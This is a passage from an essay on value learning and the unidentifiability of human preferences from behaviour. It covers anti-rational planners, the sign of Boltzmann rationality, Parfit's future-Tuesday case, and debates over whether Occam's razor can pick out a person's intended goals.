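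Meacham and Weisberg also describe what happens to the idea of utility if one insists that people always maximise it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10. Perhaps these shoppers take a special pleasure in a large percentage discount, and that pleasure could be counted as part of their utility. If every impulse, habit and bias is counted in this way, Meacham and Weisberg argue, utility is just what is left of preference after one has subtracted belief. Shoppers maximise that quantity by definition, and nobody has shown that an AI system would benefit them by maximising it too.

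Coherent choices do not determine a person's beliefs any more than they determine utilities. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that preferences that fit someone with ordinary probabilities also fit someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that people maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula for producing such beliefs. It replaces each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 8. The formula preserves the order of the beliefs, and a different decision rule can produce the same choices from them.

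Zynda responds by treating as real only what all the representations share, such as the fact that someone thinks rain more likely than snow. Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves too little to work with, because we could no longer say that someone thinks rain *much* more likely, or that one person is more confident of rain than another. For rewards, the same response would leave almost nothing, since compatible pairs share only the policy. *Realism and representations in decision theory* proposes an account of when two representations merely describe the same thing in different ways. Value learning offers a practical test. If an AI system would give a man lunch under one reward function and withhold it under another, the two functions are not merely different descriptions of the same thing.

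### Future Tuesdays

So far the question has been whether the pattern of someone's choices can show their goals to be absurd. A separate question is whether some goals are irrational whatever else a person prefers. Hume thought none are. In his view a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false judgement, and even then it is the judgement that is unreasonable. A man who wants to eat a poisonous mushroom because he thinks it is a chanterelle is wrong about what the mushroom is. An observer who follows Hume may correct people's beliefs but has to accept their ultimate goals.

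Derek Parfit's best-known counterexample, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as anyone would, except that he is indifferent to those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his and that it will hurt as much as on any other day. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational, because a pain being on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less.

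The axioms can't support Parfit here. A utility function can assign every future pain a negative utility in proportion to its severity, except for pains that fall on a Tuesday, which get zero. Someone who maximises this function on Monday violates none of the axioms. An observer who assumed he was fully rational and watched him book his operations would infer this function.

The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two interpretations of the case. In one, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then in conflict. That conflict might explain our unease without any judgment about his indifference to Tuesdays. In the other, he stays indifferent all through Tuesday. It is then hard to believe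 that he is in agony, and his preference begins to look like that of someone who expects a reliable anaesthetic.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues for a third interpretation. The man might scream on Tuesday like anyone else and still stand by the booking when asked on Wednesday. If that is possible, he is neither in conflict with himself nor numb to the pain. Either he is wrong about what is worth caring about, as Parfit thinks, or he is just very unusual. An AI system that arranges his medical appointments must either follow Hume and book the agonizing Tuesday appointment, or follow Parfit and book Wednesday over his objections.

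### Ruling goals out by hand

Parfit's sense of "rational" does exclude absurd goals, because it includes a view about which goals are worth having. Broome's rules also exclude them, because they rely on a view about which differences are worth caring about. David Lewis's constraints on interpretation limit which desires an interpreter may attribute to a person. An observer who adopts any of these must already know something about which goals are sensible, even though the observer is trying to learn people's goals.

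Competence can't take the place of this knowledge. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents could have almost any final goal. If an agent consists of a utility function and a procedure for maximising it, we can replace the function and keep the procedure. His exceptions, which don't cover indifference to Tuesdays, are goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, for example because it would need twenty years to check what its goal is.

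It is also unsafe to exclude preferences just because they sound strange. Armstrong's survey of human motives includes religious saints, self-cannibals, instinctive accountants and conceptual artists. A rule against caring about the day of the week would exclude the preference of Parfit's man, but it would also wrongly exclude that of an observant Jew who refuses a routine operation on a Saturday. The two patients differ in the reasons for their preferences, which a record of their bookings doesn't contain.

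Excluding absurd goals also undermines the assumption that people are fully rational. Suppose the observer decides that nobody enjoys resetting passwords, and that the forgetful typist would rather spend the time on something else. The typist could have written the password down but didn't. No reward function the observer still allows makes this the best choice, so the typist is not a perfect planner. The same is true of the trader if the observer decides that he wants his tokens and gets nothing out of trading. Each absurd goal the observer rules out turns some of a person's behaviour into a mistake, and once people make mistakes, the observer again doesn't know what planner they use.

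## The fully anti-rational agent

Armstrong calls a planner "fully anti-rational" if it always picks the worst available action for the person's goals. Most mistakes still give an observer some evidence of what a person was trying to do. For example, someone who takes a wrong turn on the way to the airport still ends up nearer to it than if they had stayed at home. The fully anti-rational planner misleads an observer most, because its actions are evidence for the exact opposite of the person's goals.

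### The negative of a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann construct negated pairs in which the planner −p does for a reward R whatever p would do for −R, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour. How badly −p serves a goal depends on how good p is, and −p is fully anti-rational when p is perfect. If p is a beginner's chess planner, then −p with the goal of winning plays the way a beginner plays when trying to lose, and it sometimes wins by accident.

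Negating a pair twice restores it, so nothing in the algebra identifies either the pair or its negative as the original. A pair can be its own negative only if its reward is zero everywhere, so any account that gives a person a goal has a counterpart that gives them the opposite goal.

### The sign in the Boltzmann formula

Negation sounds like a logician's trick, but it turns up in the formula that most reward-learning algorithms use. For a single choice between two cafés, A and B, the Boltzmann rule reduces to

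$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose a woman choosing between two cafés, A and B, goes to A 88% of the time. A rationality β of 2 and a value gap of 1 in A's favour give that figure, but so do a β of −2 and a gap of −1, because the formula depends only on the product of the two numbers, which is 2 in both cases. In the second case, she prefers B but usually goes to A.

A β of 4 with a gap of 0.5 would fit equally well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β can't be identified without a known reward function for calibration. Getting the size of β wrong rescales her inferred rewards without affecting this choice, but with the wrong sign, an AI system books the wrong café.

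Researchers usually fix the sign of β by restricting its range. The *Survey* and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* both restrict β to zero and above. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), β measures how good an optimiser the person is. That paper's experiments show that overestimating β is particularly harmful and that estimating it from data helps, but a scale that starts at random behaviour cannot represent anyone who does worse than random.

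The formula also works when β is negative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that expected reward rises steadily with β, across negative values as well as positive ones. Noisy and anti-rational choice therefore lie on one scale, with random choice at β = 0 in the middle. If the cafés are worth 1 and 0, the woman's average visit is worth 0.88 at β = 2, 0.5 at β = 0 and 0.12 at β = −2.

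However, negating β gives the exact negative of the planner only for one-step choices. Over several steps, the usual formula scores each action by the best outcome that could follow it. Suppose one restaurant serves a dish worth 10 and a dish worth −10, and another serves a single dish worth −1. A fully anti-rational diner goes to the first and orders the dish worth −10. A diner with a large negative β avoids the first restaurant because it serves the dish worth 10, and ends up with −1. The true negative of a Boltzmann planner has to score each action by the worst outcome that could follow it.

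*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) puts negative values to practical use. Its method learns a reward from several people's comparisons of a machine's behaviour and gives each person a trust value, which works like β and can have either sign. Someone who answers at random gets a value near zero, and the method ignores them. Someone who reliably prefers the worse behaviour gets a negative value, and the method reverses their answers. Reversing the answers is better than discarding them, because a person who is always wrong provides as much information as one who is always right, provided one can tell them apart.

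It is hard to tell which people are reliable and which are reversed, because the method predicts the same answers if the reward and everyone's trust change sign together. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable people outnumber reversed ones. The learned reward starts at zero and the method trusts everyone equally at first, so the larger group determines the reward's direction. In simulations with a reliable majority, the method found the right direction in about 99% of settings. With only one person to learn from, that person is the majority, so the method would trust them whatever they chose.

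The same symmetry arises in crowdsourcing, when nobody knows the correct answers to a set of yes-or-no questions or how accurate the workers are. If all the correct answers were reversed, and every worker who is right 80% of the time were instead right 20% of the time, the data would look the same. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions used to resolve this ambiguity. The weakest is that one particular worker is right at least half the time.

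### Other people who stay on the sofa

An anti-rational agent does worse than random, which is unusual, but people who fail in ordinary ways can look similar over a single evening. For example, five men might all watch television tonight, when exercise would have been the better choice for four of them and the fifth doesn't care.

| Man | Why he watches television | If exercise became more valuable to him | What would get him to exercise |
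|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | He slipped tonight | He would exercise more often | A moment to reconsider |
| Indifferent | No reason | It can't, unless he starts to care | Nothing he wants |
| Weak-willed | The benefits of exercise come later | He would exercise once the benefits outweighed the delay | A reward on the spot |
| Misinformed | He thinks exercise is bad for him | He wouldn't know, so nothing would change | The facts |
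| Anti-rational | It is the worse option | He would avoid exercise all the more | Television so good that it beats exercise |

The weak-willed man from the earlier example goes for a run if tonight's programme is dull enough. The anti-rational man stays in, because a duller programme makes television an even worse choice. The weak-willed man might also pay for a class in advance to commit himself to going, whereas the anti-rational man would refuse anything that made him exercise, and better information about his options would only help him find the worst one.

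A biased person also differs from a noisy one, because their errors don't average out. In *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, Armstrong imagines a shopper who values a cordless keyboard at $25, with some random variation. Before naming a price, the shopper has to think of the last two digits of their social security number, which moves the price a quarter of the way towards that number. The shopper's prices then average $31.25 instead of the $25 that random variation alone would give, and more data doesn't correct this. The shopper is systematically biased but not anti-rational, because they would still pay more for a better keyboard.

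All these tests depend on knowing what the men want, which is what the observer is trying to find out. If we assume the anti-rational man likes television more the duller it gets, he becomes an ordinary competent man with odd taste. The tests can show that his choices respond to the quality of the programmes, which distinguishes him from the indifferent man, but not whether he wants dull programmes or fails to avoid them.

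Watching how someone's choices change as they learn seems more promising, but those changes alone don't rule out an anti-rational agent. One reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* imagines a small child offered a cupcake and a cricket. At first the child eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time the child reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. The reader suggests that people prefer what they drift towards as they gain experience, which is a sensible assumption and weaker than full rationality. However, an anti-rational child would also improve with practice, getting better at picking the snack they hated. The smile makes that explanation hard to believe, and it is a different kind of evidence from the choice.

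### Two switches

Even if the observer rules out anti-rational planning and assumes that everyone chooses the best option given their beliefs, the reversal can return through those beliefs.

A cabin has two switches, the left for heating and the right for air conditioning. A guest presses the left switch. Perhaps he wants to be warm and knows what the switches do, or perhaps he wants to be cold and has the two switches mixed up. On the first reading, warmth is worth 1 to him and cold 0, so the left switch scores 1 and the right 0. On the second, warmth is worth −1 and cold 0. He expects cold from the left switch, which therefore scores 0, and warmth from the right, which scores −1. On both readings, he plans without error and presses left.

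With more than two outcomes, exactly negating the rewards can fail to reproduce the same choices. Suppose the first guest values a warm room at 1, a mild room at 0.9 and a cold room at 0. He prefers a mild room for certain to a coin toss between warm and cold, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. A guest who has the negative rewards and confuses warm with cold would take the coin toss, since −0.5 is more than −0.9. An observer can repair the second reading by making cold worth 1, mild 0.9 and warm 0. This guest, who still confuses warm with cold, agrees with the first one about every gamble but prefers cold to warmth. More generally, an observer can rearrange a person's goals among the outcomes in any way and still predict the same choices, as long as the observer rearranges the person's beliefs to match.

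Some useful algorithms allow for false beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) treats clumsy actions as nearly optimal given the person's mistaken idea of how the controls work. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this approach inferred people's intentions more accurately. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) recovers what a foraging agent believes about its task, and can test for superstitions such as a false belief that two food sources are linked. But the researcher first has to specify the set of possible beliefs. If that set includes the swapped switches and the goal is also unknown, one press of a switch isn't enough to distinguish the two guests.

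One can object that the second guest would soon notice his mistake. The left switch warms the room, so anybody who wanted to be cold would try the other one. If he wants to be cold but still presses the left switch after a week of warm evenings, he must either misperceive the temperature or keep blaming the weather. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* builds this objection into its model. The agent may begin with a wrong estimate of its own reward, even a completely reversed one, but the estimate has to converge on the truth, so the model rules out a permanent reversal. This is a good reason to reject the second guest, though it depends on an assumption about how people learn as well as one about how they plan.

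Some decisions also offer no chance to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and must call or fold. Only four tens would beat her, which is an unlikely hand, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting as if he had it. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win big, and trust his confidence, which suggests that she will lose. For this hand, the two goals are exact negatives of each other, yet Alice plans rationally either way and neither belief is peculiar. Her other choices, such as what she does when she knows Bob's cards, might help distinguish the two explanations, as might examining how she reached her decision.

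### Is such an agent possible?

An agent can reliably choose the worst action only if it knows which action is worst. A chess player who moved at random in a position with thirty legal moves would find the worst one about once in thirty tries. A player who found it every time would have to foresee the opponent's replies as well as a champion does. This player would rank the moves as a brilliant player trying to lose would, and then make the same move. This raises the question of what could make it true that one of these two players wants to win.

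Armstrong's answer is that an anti-rational agent differs from a competent one only in how we describe it. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating things as rational agents in order to predict them, whereas Armstrong wants to find out what to do for people. An AI system without our shared faculty for guessing each other's preferences could predict us perfectly and conclude that we are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view "It would not be wrong."

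Veedrac, the reader whose comment prompted the essay, finds this hard to believe. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. Veedrac compares a reward function to a temperature scale. We can assign bigger numbers to hotter things or to colder things, as Anders Celsius did in his original scale, which put boiling at 0 and freezing at 100. But that choice doesn't make it a matter of interpretation whether soup is hotter than ice.

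The thermometer comparison is good but limited. We can tell which way a thermometer runs by putting it in hot water, but Veedrac has not yet given an equivalent test for preferences. Armstrong replies that it is enough to have preferences in a subjective sense, which we can define through our own empathy and reflection. This may be enough to build an AI system that treats us well, but it is a less satisfying account of what would be wrong with a system that starved everyone because it had adopted the negative description. If no fact favours our reading, that system is not mistaken about us, and our only objection is that we don't like what it does.

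The other answer is that some fact about the agent settles what its goal is. Philosophers have disagreed about which facts count. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Donald Davidson, who tried to work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed all the physical facts as evidence. The behavioural approach has gradually lost favour. Lewis's approach lets us look for the goal in at least three places inside the agent.

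One possible difference is in what the agent represents. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggests that a reward function properly applies to an agent that predicts the results of its actions and picks the one that scores highest, as a chess program does. An anti-rational agent would then be one that computes a score and picks the lowest. But a route planner also picks the lowest score, which is travel time, and we don't conclude that it is trying to cause delays and failing. We call a number a cost when the system minimises it and a reward when the system maximises it. If that is all these words mean, every anti-rational agent is a competent agent whose costs we have mislabelled as rewards. Another commenter imagines a chess program that minimises a negated score, running on a computer that stores positive and negative numbers with their representations swapped.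 Its wires carry the same signals as those of the ordinary program on an ordinary computer.

The goal might instead lie in what the agent feels. This is Veedrac's own view, and it allows for anti-rational agents. A woman could be miserable when hungry and content when fed, yet refuse every meal. But feelings can't be all that people want, since soldiers and new parents knowingly choose a good deal of misery. It would also be a remarkable coincidence that creatures generally avoid what feels bad if feelings and avoidance were unrelated. Perhaps pain is bad partly because it moves us to stop it. If so, a creature that skilfully pursued "agony" all its life might not be in agony.

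The goal might instead be what the agent endorses. A smoker who wants to quit, says so and buys nicotine patches has a goal that his smoking works against. But he is far from fully anti-rational, because talking and buying patches are also actions, and they serve his goal. A fully anti-rational agent would also choose words that worked against its goal. If asking for food would get it fed, it would ask to go hungry. Its private deliberations wouldn't help identify the goal either if they too led it to endorse whatever served it worst.

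So R can be an anti-rational agent's goal, in any sense beyond our description, only if some part of the agent is not reversed, such as a feeling, a judgement or a set of plans. If everything about the agent is directed towards −R, "it really wants R" seems to mean nothing. This is a reason to doubt that a fully anti-rational agent is possible. But an observer who has only the policy can't use it to dismiss the negated pair, because the policy doesn't include the part that would have to be unreversed.

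### Anti-rational in places

The same argument makes partial reversal more plausible. Suppose a man insults exactly the people he most wants to impress. He also chooses their presents carefully and lies awake afterwards composing apologies, which are good reasons to think he wanted to impress them. It makes sense to attribute that goal to him, even though his insults defeat it, because he acts sensibly on it in other parts of his life.

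The algebra is as permissive here as before. Let g(s) be −1 in the states where a reading reverses the person and +1 everywhere else, and write gR for the reward function that multiplies R(s, a) by g(s). Define a new planner q by q(R) = p(gR). Then

$$q(gR) = p(g \cdot gR) = p(R) = \pi$$

because multiplying by g twice changes nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar split, with one planner-reward pair in some states and a different pair in the others. If someone's life divides into ten domains, there are 1,024 ways to choose the signs. In the Boltzmann model, one would let β change sign from one situation to another. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) studies a β that varies with the state, and acknowledges that the extra parameters might look redundant, since some cost function can already produce any pattern of behaviour.

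Requiring a goal to concern outcomes rather than situations would reduce the number of readings. If being fed is worth the same to a man everywhere, we can't call him rational about food at home and anti-rational about it on holiday. Domains that share outcomes must then have the same sign. The requirement helps only where domains do share outcomes, and the observer has to decide which outcomes are the same, as with Maurice and his two ways of staying at home.

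Companies already have to make judgements of this sort. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong discusses a social network that wants to show its users less clickbait, roughly meaning posts that people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. A click normally counts as evidence that someone wanted a post, but not when the post is clickbait, and the programmers decide which posts are clickbait when they label the examples. Armstrong thinks they can reasonably use their own sense of what people want, because users mostly share it, but that they should know they are doing so. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives the example of a man who sets out for milk and keeps coming home with milk and sweets. He may have a compulsion, or he may like sweets and not want to admit it.

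A partial reversal can also be hard to notice. If we reverse only the evenings of the man who eats lunch and watches television, exercise is worth −1 to him and television −0.4. His planner now aims for the worse of the two, but it counts the delayed harm of exercise at only 30%, so it picks television by mistake and the two errors cancel out. On this reading he gets the best possible day, whereas on the true one he gets 1.4 out of a possible 2. An observer who assumed that people are good at getting what they want would prefer the reversed reading, and an AI system that acted on it would leave him watching television instead of helping him exercise.

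## Whether preferring simple explanations excludes the absurd ones

Many of these readings seem needlessly complicated. If a man eats lunch every day, saying that he likes lunch seems simpler than saying that he hates it and always fails to avoid it. When several theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. If the rule also worked here, an AI system could infer what people want without any special assumptions about human minds. Armstrong writes in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that he initially thought this might work.

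### Simplicity in bits

Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million nines have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin worked out the idea early in the computer age. *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025) describes the resulting version of the razor, which is to choose the shortest program that generates all of the observed data and nothing else. Here the data are a person's policy π, and each candidate explanation is a program for a compatible pair.

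Each extra bit of length halves an explanation's prior probability. *Occam's Razor* justifies this rate with coin tosses. A program that stores the sequence HTTHHT gives those six tosses a probability of 1, while a program for a fair coin gives them 1/64, but storing the sequence takes six extra bits. If six extra bits reduced a program's prior probability by less than a factor of 64, we would eventually conclude that every fair coin's tosses were predetermined. An explanation 10 bits longer than its rival therefore starts out about 1,000 times less probable.

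The length of a program depends on the programming language. Any language can imitate any other given a translator program, so switching languages changes an object's complexity by at most the length of the translator. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) concludes that complexity is a property of the object itself. That is fair when the differences in complexity are large, but a translator can be thousands of bits long, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two explanations that differ by 10 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could even design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages those are.

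There is also no algorithm for computing complexity. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. But that second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string it printed couldn't be that complex. So nobody can rank the pairs compatible with a man's behaviour by calculating the complexity of each, but one can still prove that some pairs are never much more complex than others.

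### Two proofs

Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs use a few conversions, each of which turns a compatible pair into one of the three degenerate pairs or into its own negative. To produce the greedy pair, for example, a program applies the planner to the reward function to get π, then builds the greedy pair from π. All of this takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of the conversions adds more than c bits to the complexity of any pair.

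Proposition 7 follows almost at once. Take the simplest pair compatible with π, whatever it is, and convert it into the greedy pair. The conversion adds at most c bits, so

$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \;\leq\; \min_{p(R)=\pi} K(p,R) + c$$

where K stands for complexity. The same reasoning applies to the indifferent planner with its zero reward, and to the negated greedy pair. All three are within c bits of the minimum.

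Proposition 8 concerns a pair and its negative. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) adds at most c bits, and so does turning it back. The two complexities therefore can't differ by more than c in either direction:

$$|K(-p,-R) - K(p,R)| \;\leq\; c$$

Since this is true of every pair, it is true of the intended one.

Neither proposition establishes which pair is simplest, and both hold whether or not it is the intended one. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with a woman's policy takes 1,000,000 bits, and c is 100. By Proposition 7, the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100 bits each. If the intended pair is the simplest one, Occam's razor selects it, and the degenerate pairs could be up to 10³⁰ times less probable. If the intended pair takes 1,050,000 bits, Occam's razor all but excludes it.

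Accepting explanations that only roughly fit wouldn't get rid of the degenerate pairs. Suppose an observer finds a sensible pair that captures the woman's habits but not every yawn, and so generates a policy, π′, slightly different from hers. The same conversions turn π′ into a greedy pair that fits her real behaviour exactly as well as the sensible pair does and is at most c bits more complex.

### Does the intended pair take more bits?

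Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the intended pair is well above the minimum complexity. They state this as Conjecture 9 and give three informal arguments for it, but no proof. The first is that human preferences and errors are very complicated. The second is that philosophers and economists have tried for many years to separate the two and haven't found a simple way to do it. The third and most important is that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks, namely which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

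The conjecture can be hard to believe because we find it easy to tell what people want. Armstrong answers that this is easy for us because we share a faculty for guessing each other's preferences. Writing that faculty as a program would take a great deal of code, much as walking is easy for a child but hard to program.

In a draft from January 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann make the information argument more precise with a bias function, B. For each state, it takes the reward of what the person does and subtracts the highest immediate reward available:

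$$B(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) - \max_a R(s,a)$$

For the man who eats lunch and then watches television when exercise would have been better, the function takes these values:

| Pair | B at lunch | B in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Intended pair | 0 | −0.6 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy pair | 0 | 0 |
| Negated greedy pair | −1 | −1 |

For any person, each degenerate pair gives the same value in every state. Only the intended pair contains information about this man in particular. For a real person, B would have an entry for every situation they could ever be in. It would have to mark offering more for a keyboard after thinking of a high number as a mistake, but not paying more for chocolate that tastes better.

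This version of B looks only at immediate rewards, so a student who stays in to revise instead of going to a party would get a negative score even if she was right to stay in. Comparing her policy with the best long-term policy would fix this, and the rest of the argument would stay the same.

A program for the intended pair needs only a short extra routine to print both π and B, so the pair can't be much simpler than the two together. The chain rule in *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* splits the complexity of two objects into the complexity of the first and whatever the second adds. Up to a small error, this gives

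$$K(\pi, B) \approx K(\pi) + K(B \mid \pi)$$

K(B | π) is the length of the shortest program that produces a person's biases, B, when given their policy, π. The degenerate pairs have a complexity only slightly above K(π), while the intended pair has a complexity of at least K(π) + K(B | π). The conjecture therefore holds if deriving a person's biases from their policy takes a long program.

The draft that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to the 2018 NeurIPS conference turned the conjecture into a theorem by assuming that π and B together take at least 5C bits more than π alone, where C plays much the same role as c. One reviewer expected the central claim to hold but called this a strong assumption without a justification. The reviewer suspected that the 5 was there to make the proof work, pointed out that C might be large, and asked for more rigorous support and a limit on the size of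 the constant. The reviewer found the authors' response convincing and raised the score. Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without studying any humans. The published paper presents the central claim as a conjecture, which seems the right status for it.

Armstrong later gave a shorter version of the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. People's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy does, so the policy alone can't determine them. A commenter wondered whether this was true, since much of the detail in behaviour has nothing to do with preferences. But the intended pair of biases and preferences must reproduce the whole policy, including that detail, so the detail doesn't make the pair any simpler. Armstrong replied that "humans are always fully rational" explains all behaviour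 and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. It certainly explains all behaviour, but the claim that it is strictly simpler restates the conjecture.

### A simpler way to generate a person

Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity but argued that none of the three arguments shows that the intended pair is more complex than they are. He proposed a rival hypothesis, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy π. If so, the shortest program for π works by applying the intended planner to the intended reward function. The degenerate pairs are built from π, so they require that program plus some additional code. A search that tried programs in order of length would therefore find the intended pair first.

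A chess program illustrates how this could happen. Suppose someone records the move it makes in every possible position. The record would be far too long to print, and the shortest way to generate it is probably the program itself, which scores positions and searches ahead. The scoring rule contains information that isn't in the record, such as how the program would play if a different rule replaced it. But including this information doesn't require a longer program, because the shortest one already contains the rule.

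Kokotajlo's answer to the information argument is roughly that every way of generating a policy, including the shortest, contains more information than the policy. He answers the first argument by saying that a person's policy is complicated too, so the complexity of the intended pair matters only in comparison with the alternatives. He also thinks the long search by philosophers and economists proves little, since physicists haven't finished theirs either.

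He then applied the whole argument to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, with laws L and initial conditions C, such that

$$L(C) = E$$

This has the same form as p(R) = π, and it also has degenerate solutions. The initial conditions could be an empty void, and the only law could be that E happens. Or the initial conditions could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. Neither solution is much more complex than the shortest program for E. Kokotajlo argued that if Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning were sound, it would show that Occam's razor can't find the laws of nature, which few philosophers of science would accept.

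Armstrong replied with a comparison to compressed files. Suppose one file unzips into a picture, and another unzips into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. If both files are as small as possible and the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the second file must be larger. The first picture stands for the policy and the second for the person's biases. Kokotajlo objected that this begs the question, because if his hypothesis is true, the biases are not independent of the policy in the relevant sense. He is right, because asking whether the second picture adds anything is the same as asking whether K(B | π) is large.

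Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, but he took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it. That evidence is weaker than it looks. If Kokotajlo is right, one short recipe is to run every program of the right length until one prints the policy, then read off the planner and reward function it uses. For a human policy, this would take far too long for anyone to finish, so we would not have found the answer even if it existed.

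Armstrong also worked out how much extra information the intended pair could contain if it were close to the minimum. If n programs generate the policy and are no longer than the intended one, picking out the intended program takes about log₂(n) bits, which is 10 bits for a thousand programs and 20 for a million. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many equally short programs there are. Rohin Shah expects a great many. He argued that if N pairs are about as complex as the intended pair, the chance that the intended one is the simplest is roughly 1 in N. Kokotajlo answered that a search for the shortest program doesn't choose at random, and that a theory with a small twist added is always longer than the theory without it. His answer covers alternatives that are modified copies of the intended pair, but not those that generate the behaviour in some entirely different way, and there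 may be plenty of those for something as untidy as a brain.

### People and planets

Shah agreed with Kokotajlo that the argument also applies to physics, but drew a different lesson. An observer who only wants to predict things can ignore the division into laws and initial conditions, or into planner and reward. The division matters for questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as Kokotajlo's example of what would have happened if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the only law is that E happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would have been safe.

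Shah doubted that the simplest combination of laws and initial conditions would give usable answers to such questions. If it did, he would expect that to be because the universe really runs on simple laws that don't depend on its initial state. He would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behavior. The comparison with physics therefore depends on how brains work. If they worked like chess programs, Occam's razor would have a good chance of finding the goal. What we know about brains makes this unlikely, though it doesn't rule out something looser that still deserves to be called a goal.

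A commenter pointed out another difference. The laws of physics take the state of the universe at one moment and produce its state at the next, so the universe's history contains an enormous number of examples of the same laws acting on different inputs. A planner takes a whole reward function and returns a whole policy, and an observer sees it do so only once for each person. Nobody can give the man different values and see what his planner does with them. Even paying him to exercise wouldn't provide a second example, because his policy already includes his response to the offer.

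Kokotajlo himself suspected, for his own reasons, that Occam's razor is insufficient. One reason is that better theories of the brain will probably describe it with many components instead of two. People would then have to decide which components an AI system should serve and which it should improve on. Even the chess program that holds on to its bishops raises this problem. The shortest program that produces its moves would presumably contain a line that gives bishops a high value, but a reader of that line couldn't tell whether the value was a mistake.

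His most persuasive example for the other side is a man who talks about helping the poor but gives little, gives it ineffectively and makes sure people notice. He may care about the poor and have a separate excuse for each failing, or he may want other people, and himself, to believe that he cares. The second explanation is much simpler, so most of us would think it more likely. This does use Occam's razor to infer what someone wants, but both explanations assume that the man's actions tend to serve his goals. Without that assumption, an observer would also have to consider that the man wants to look heartless but is very bad at achieving this.

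### Counting running time

Kokotajlo also worried that the shortest program for a person's policy might have nothing to do with that person. Suppose a universe with very simple laws had inhabitants who simulated our universe and wrote out the person's policy in giant letters. A program that ran their universe until the letters appeared and then read them could be shorter than any description of the person's brain. It would also be absurdly slow, so Kokotajlo thought a measure of simplicity for finite minds should take speed into account.

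Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the programs for the planner and the reward function, and the other adds the running time itself:

$$Kt = \text{length} + \log(\text{time}), \qquad KT = \text{length} + \text{time}$$

If the simulated universe took 10¹²⁰ steps, Kt would add only about 400 bits, which might not be enough to exclude it, but KT would exclude it.

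Proposition 10 states that the degenerate pairs remain near the minimum under both measures. The indifferent planner, which is paired with zero reward, never uses the reward function, so running it takes about as long as running π. The greedy planner is slower. To choose a chess move, it checks the reward of every legal move, and each check requires running π again. With 30 legal moves, it takes about 30 times as long as π. This adds only about 5 bits to Kt, but KT counts every step.

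To avoid the charge, Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the source code of the reward function. If the code has the form "1 for whatever π does, otherwise 0", the planner runs π once and copies its move. Otherwise, it searches for the highest reward as before. It makes the same choices as the original planner, but makes this one quickly. The device looks contrived, because the original definition gives the planner only a function, not a program. This matters little, however, because the indifferent pair doesn't need the device, and an AI system that adopted the zero reward would have no reason to do anything for the man.

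As with Proposition 7, this doesn't show that the intended pair does worse. Kokotajlo replied that the intended pair might be the best way to generate the policy on a measure that includes speed, and the proof doesn't rule this out. Including speed does at least remove his giant letters.

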